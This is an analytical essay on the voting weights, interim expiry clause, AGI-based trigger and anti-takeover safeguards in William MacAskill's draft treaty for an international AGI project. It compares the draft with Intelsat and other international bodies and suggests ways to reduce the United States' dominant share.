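The line between major and ordinary decisions also gives the United States considerable control. Members need the organisation's approval to train a model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and the organisation can change this threshold. Such a change is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so the United States could set the threshold for everyone else on its own.

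MacAskill describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. Most of these gaps would be easy to close, and it is better to find them before a treaty is signed.

### A date without a default

According to the draft, the treaty is the basis of an interim arrangement. "Definitive arrangements" are due by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever comes first. The 2045 deadline would therefore apply only if AGI had not arrived by 2040.

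A temporary treaty serves one of MacAskill's stated aims for the project, which is to avoid locking in major decisions. But the draft does not specify what happens if the members have not agreed on a successor by the set date. The organisation would presumably carry on under the old weights. The United States can block an amendment with its 52 per cent of the vote, and it can decline to sign a new treaty.

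The clause is weaker in some ways than the one in Intelsat's interim agreement, which obliged the United States to convene a conference and required the successor to be open to all members of a UN agency. MacAskill's draft requires no one to call a meeting and sets no principles for the successor. Under the draft, a government could meet all its obligations until 2045 and then propose 52 per cent of the vote again.

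Counting from AGI also creates a dispute about when the period starts. The draft says an expert committee will decide this if necessary, but not who appoints the experts. Their appointment is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could choose them by simple majority.

The definition gives the experts a lot of discretion. In its 2025 study of Intelsat, Forethought defined AGI as AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically valuable *cognitive* work. MacAskill's later definition covers all useful tasks and adds that the AI must be cheaper. Read literally, that includes plumbing and nursing, so an AI that outperformed every scientist, programmer and general would not start the time limit until robots could also do manual work for less than people charge. The interim weights might then last for many years after the technology had become decisive.

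### Options for a stronger clause, and what they cost

The founders could write the successor formula into the treaty at the start, as the members of the ESM did for their temporary corrections. MacAskill's plan already has such a formula for the 10 per cent of votes that goes to countries in good standing. If the members used it for all the votes, the United States, with about 4 per cent of the world's population, would have about 2.4 per cent of the votes, and no American government would sign such a treaty.

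A formula based on use, like Intelsat's, would be easier to accept but might not shift much voting weight. At Intelsat, part of the fall in the American share came from new members' traffic. If American companies were the heaviest users of the project's AI, the same formula would raise the American share.

A mixture might work better. Suppose a third of the votes depended on population, a third on GDP at market exchange rates and a third on investment. If every country joined and the United States kept 52 per cent of the investment, it would have about

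$$\frac{4 + 24 + 52}{3} \approx 27\%$$

That is the largest share by far, but less than the third it would need to block a major decision alone.

Negotiating any formula into the treaty would take time. Interim terms let governments reach a deal on Intelsat quickly, and Forethought argues that speed would matter for an AGI project too. If AGI is only a few years away, governments that insist on settling the final weights first may end up with no treaty. They might agree faster on a formula that would apply only if later talks failed, because neither side would have to treat it as final.

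The most obvious default that would hurt the privileged state is one vote per country, which most treaties already use. In a body of 40 members, it would cut the United States' share of the vote from 52 per cent to 2.5 per cent, giving it a strong reason to negotiate. But it would also give the other 39 members a reason to stall instead, because any compromise that left the United States with more than one vote in 40 would be worse for them than waiting. The United States would probably leave before the default took effect.

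Letting the whole treaty expire would be worse. Brazil had to renegotiate each time the coffee agreement ran out because it needed the other exporters. If the AGI treaty lapsed, so would the ban on training advanced models outside the project. All members would lose, but the country with the strongest AI industry would probably lose least, so the threat of expiry would strengthen its bargaining position.

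The treaty could reduce the American share gradually if the members miss the due date for agreeing on new weights. The share would fall by three percentage points a year until they agree, with the lost votes going to the other members. The United States would lose its ordinary majority after one year, at 49 per cent, and its power to block major decisions alone after seven, at 31. This would give it a reason to settle early, while the other members would gain votes only slowly. The treaty would also have to prevent the United States from stopping the decline with its own votes, for example by requiring most of the other members to agree to any postponement.

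A cap on one member's votes is simpler. It should apply to votes rather than equity, so that the American voting share could not grow when companies bought shares. Under a two-thirds rule, a member with 40 per cent of the votes can still block any proposal, so the founders of an AI body would need either a cap of a third or less or a rule like Intelsat's, under which a proposal could pass if all but three governors supported it.

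Members invest in proportion to their equity, so a member whose votes are capped below its equity share pays for equity that carries no votes. MacAskill writes that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. The United States, with 52 per cent of the equity, would pay $520 billion of that, and a 40 per cent cap would leave $120 billion of its investment without votes. Congress might well refuse to pay, or cut the investment to match the cap, and other members would then have to make up the difference.

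ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, is a precedent for a member paying the most without having control. According to *Lit review of some international organisations*, the EU has 45 per cent of the votes, other members have about 10 per cent each, and many issues are decided by unanimity. When decisions must be unanimous, the weights and their expiry matter less, but any one member can block a decision. MacAskill wants the United States to be able to take most decisions alone, partly because this is quicker.

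A treaty can tie a change in voting weights to an event instead of a date. This suits a technology whose timing nobody can predict, and MacAskill combines the event with a final date to prevent an indefinite wait. A good trigger leaves no room for dispute. The rotation of votes in the ECB's Governing Council depended on the number of governors, which anyone can count. Experts could disagree for years about whether a machine can do nearly all human work, and the state with the most to lose would have the best access to the evidence.

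The draft's oversight rule suggests a better trigger. Members that train large models outside the project must accept oversight to verify that they are not giving those models the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The same inspectors could check when the project's own models acquire that ability, and the interim period could run from then. It would start much earlier than if it ran from full AGI, perhaps so early that the project's models would already have the ability when governments signed. The United States would want something in return for such a short interim period.

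Founders can also let a change take effect without the losers' consent, which is how two producers of nuclear materials lost their seats on the IAEA's Board. In an AI body, the treaty could let new voting rules pass with, say, two thirds of the members and two thirds of the votes not held by the United States. The clause would have to cover only the voting rules. Otherwise the other members could also use it to rewrite the rules on safety, profits or the location of data centres, and a state that provides half of the money would not accept that risk.

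### Would the leading state join, and would it stay?

All these options make the treaty less attractive to the United States, the country whose membership matters most. It opposed even a scientific panel with no power over it, so it seems unlikely to accept a schedule for losing votes over AGI.

MacAskill argues that other countries have bargaining power. They could share the cost, let their researchers take part and give the project priority for scarce chips. They could also withhold the machines needed to make chips, close their markets to American AI or build a rival. He concedes that many of these threats are far from likely today, but thinks governments would act differently if they believed AGI was close. He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the United States.

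That last argument applies only to the plan as he wrote it. A plan that ended the American majority on a fixed date would require much more, and the threats behind it would have to be believable.

The allies' bargaining power may also be temporary. Forethought points out that the United States depends more on other countries for AI than it did for satellites, especially on the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for producing chips, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. This could change if the United States built up its own industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. The allies are therefore in their strongest position before they sign. If they accept a promise to negotiate later, they may have little left to offer by then, which makes the commitment problem severe.

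MacAskill's list of founders further weakens the allies by leaving out Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC is one of their strongest sources of leverage. He leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could invest as "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a reduced price in exchange for chip factories, but it would not have a founder's say.

The comparison with Intelsat also depends on how governments expect the technology to develop. In 1964 governments expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States gave up future votes that it did not expect to keep. Forethought concedes that if American dominance in AI grows over time, the United States may be less willing to make this trade. A government that expects to be further ahead in ten years has good reason to refuse a schedule for reducing its votes, or to sign one and renegotiate later from a stronger position.

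Even a state that has signed can leave. The draft has no clause on withdrawal. Under the draft, at least half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States, and the rest must be in "a Founding Member country or countries". The United States is a founding member, so this wording would allow all the capacity to be there.

MacAskill's summary includes two safeguards against a takeover besides the voting rules. The data centres have kill switches that the leaders of every founding member can use. The project also encrypts the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and divides them among the founders, so that nobody can use them unless two thirds of the founders agree. These safeguards would protect the smaller members better than any voting rule, because they would work against a government that had stopped respecting the treaty. But the draft treaty mentions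 neither. In a footnote, MacAskill acknowledges that the United States might not accept kill switches and suggests a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own.

It is uncertain how well such checks would work. American soldiers and engineers could reach switches in American data centres. The project would have to unlock a model to use it, and a government that controlled the building might then copy its weights. The milder version leaves the United States with its own chips, which could be half of the total or more. Forethought lists as an open question whether anyone could enforce commitments by technical means if one member gained a decisive strategic advantage.

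If no one could, the expiry date would matter mostly in the years before that point. The members would choose the company, settle the AI's basic aims and decide on the first deployments during the interim period, while the United States had 52 per cent of the votes. The votes that other countries received five years after AGI might then cover much smaller questions, as the votes in Intelsat did once the satellites were up. The United States might hand them over on time for that reason. Countries that want influence over how AGI turns out would do better to use their bargaining power on the rules for major decisions during the interim period, such as requiring the consent of six founders, than on a larger share of the votes afterwards.
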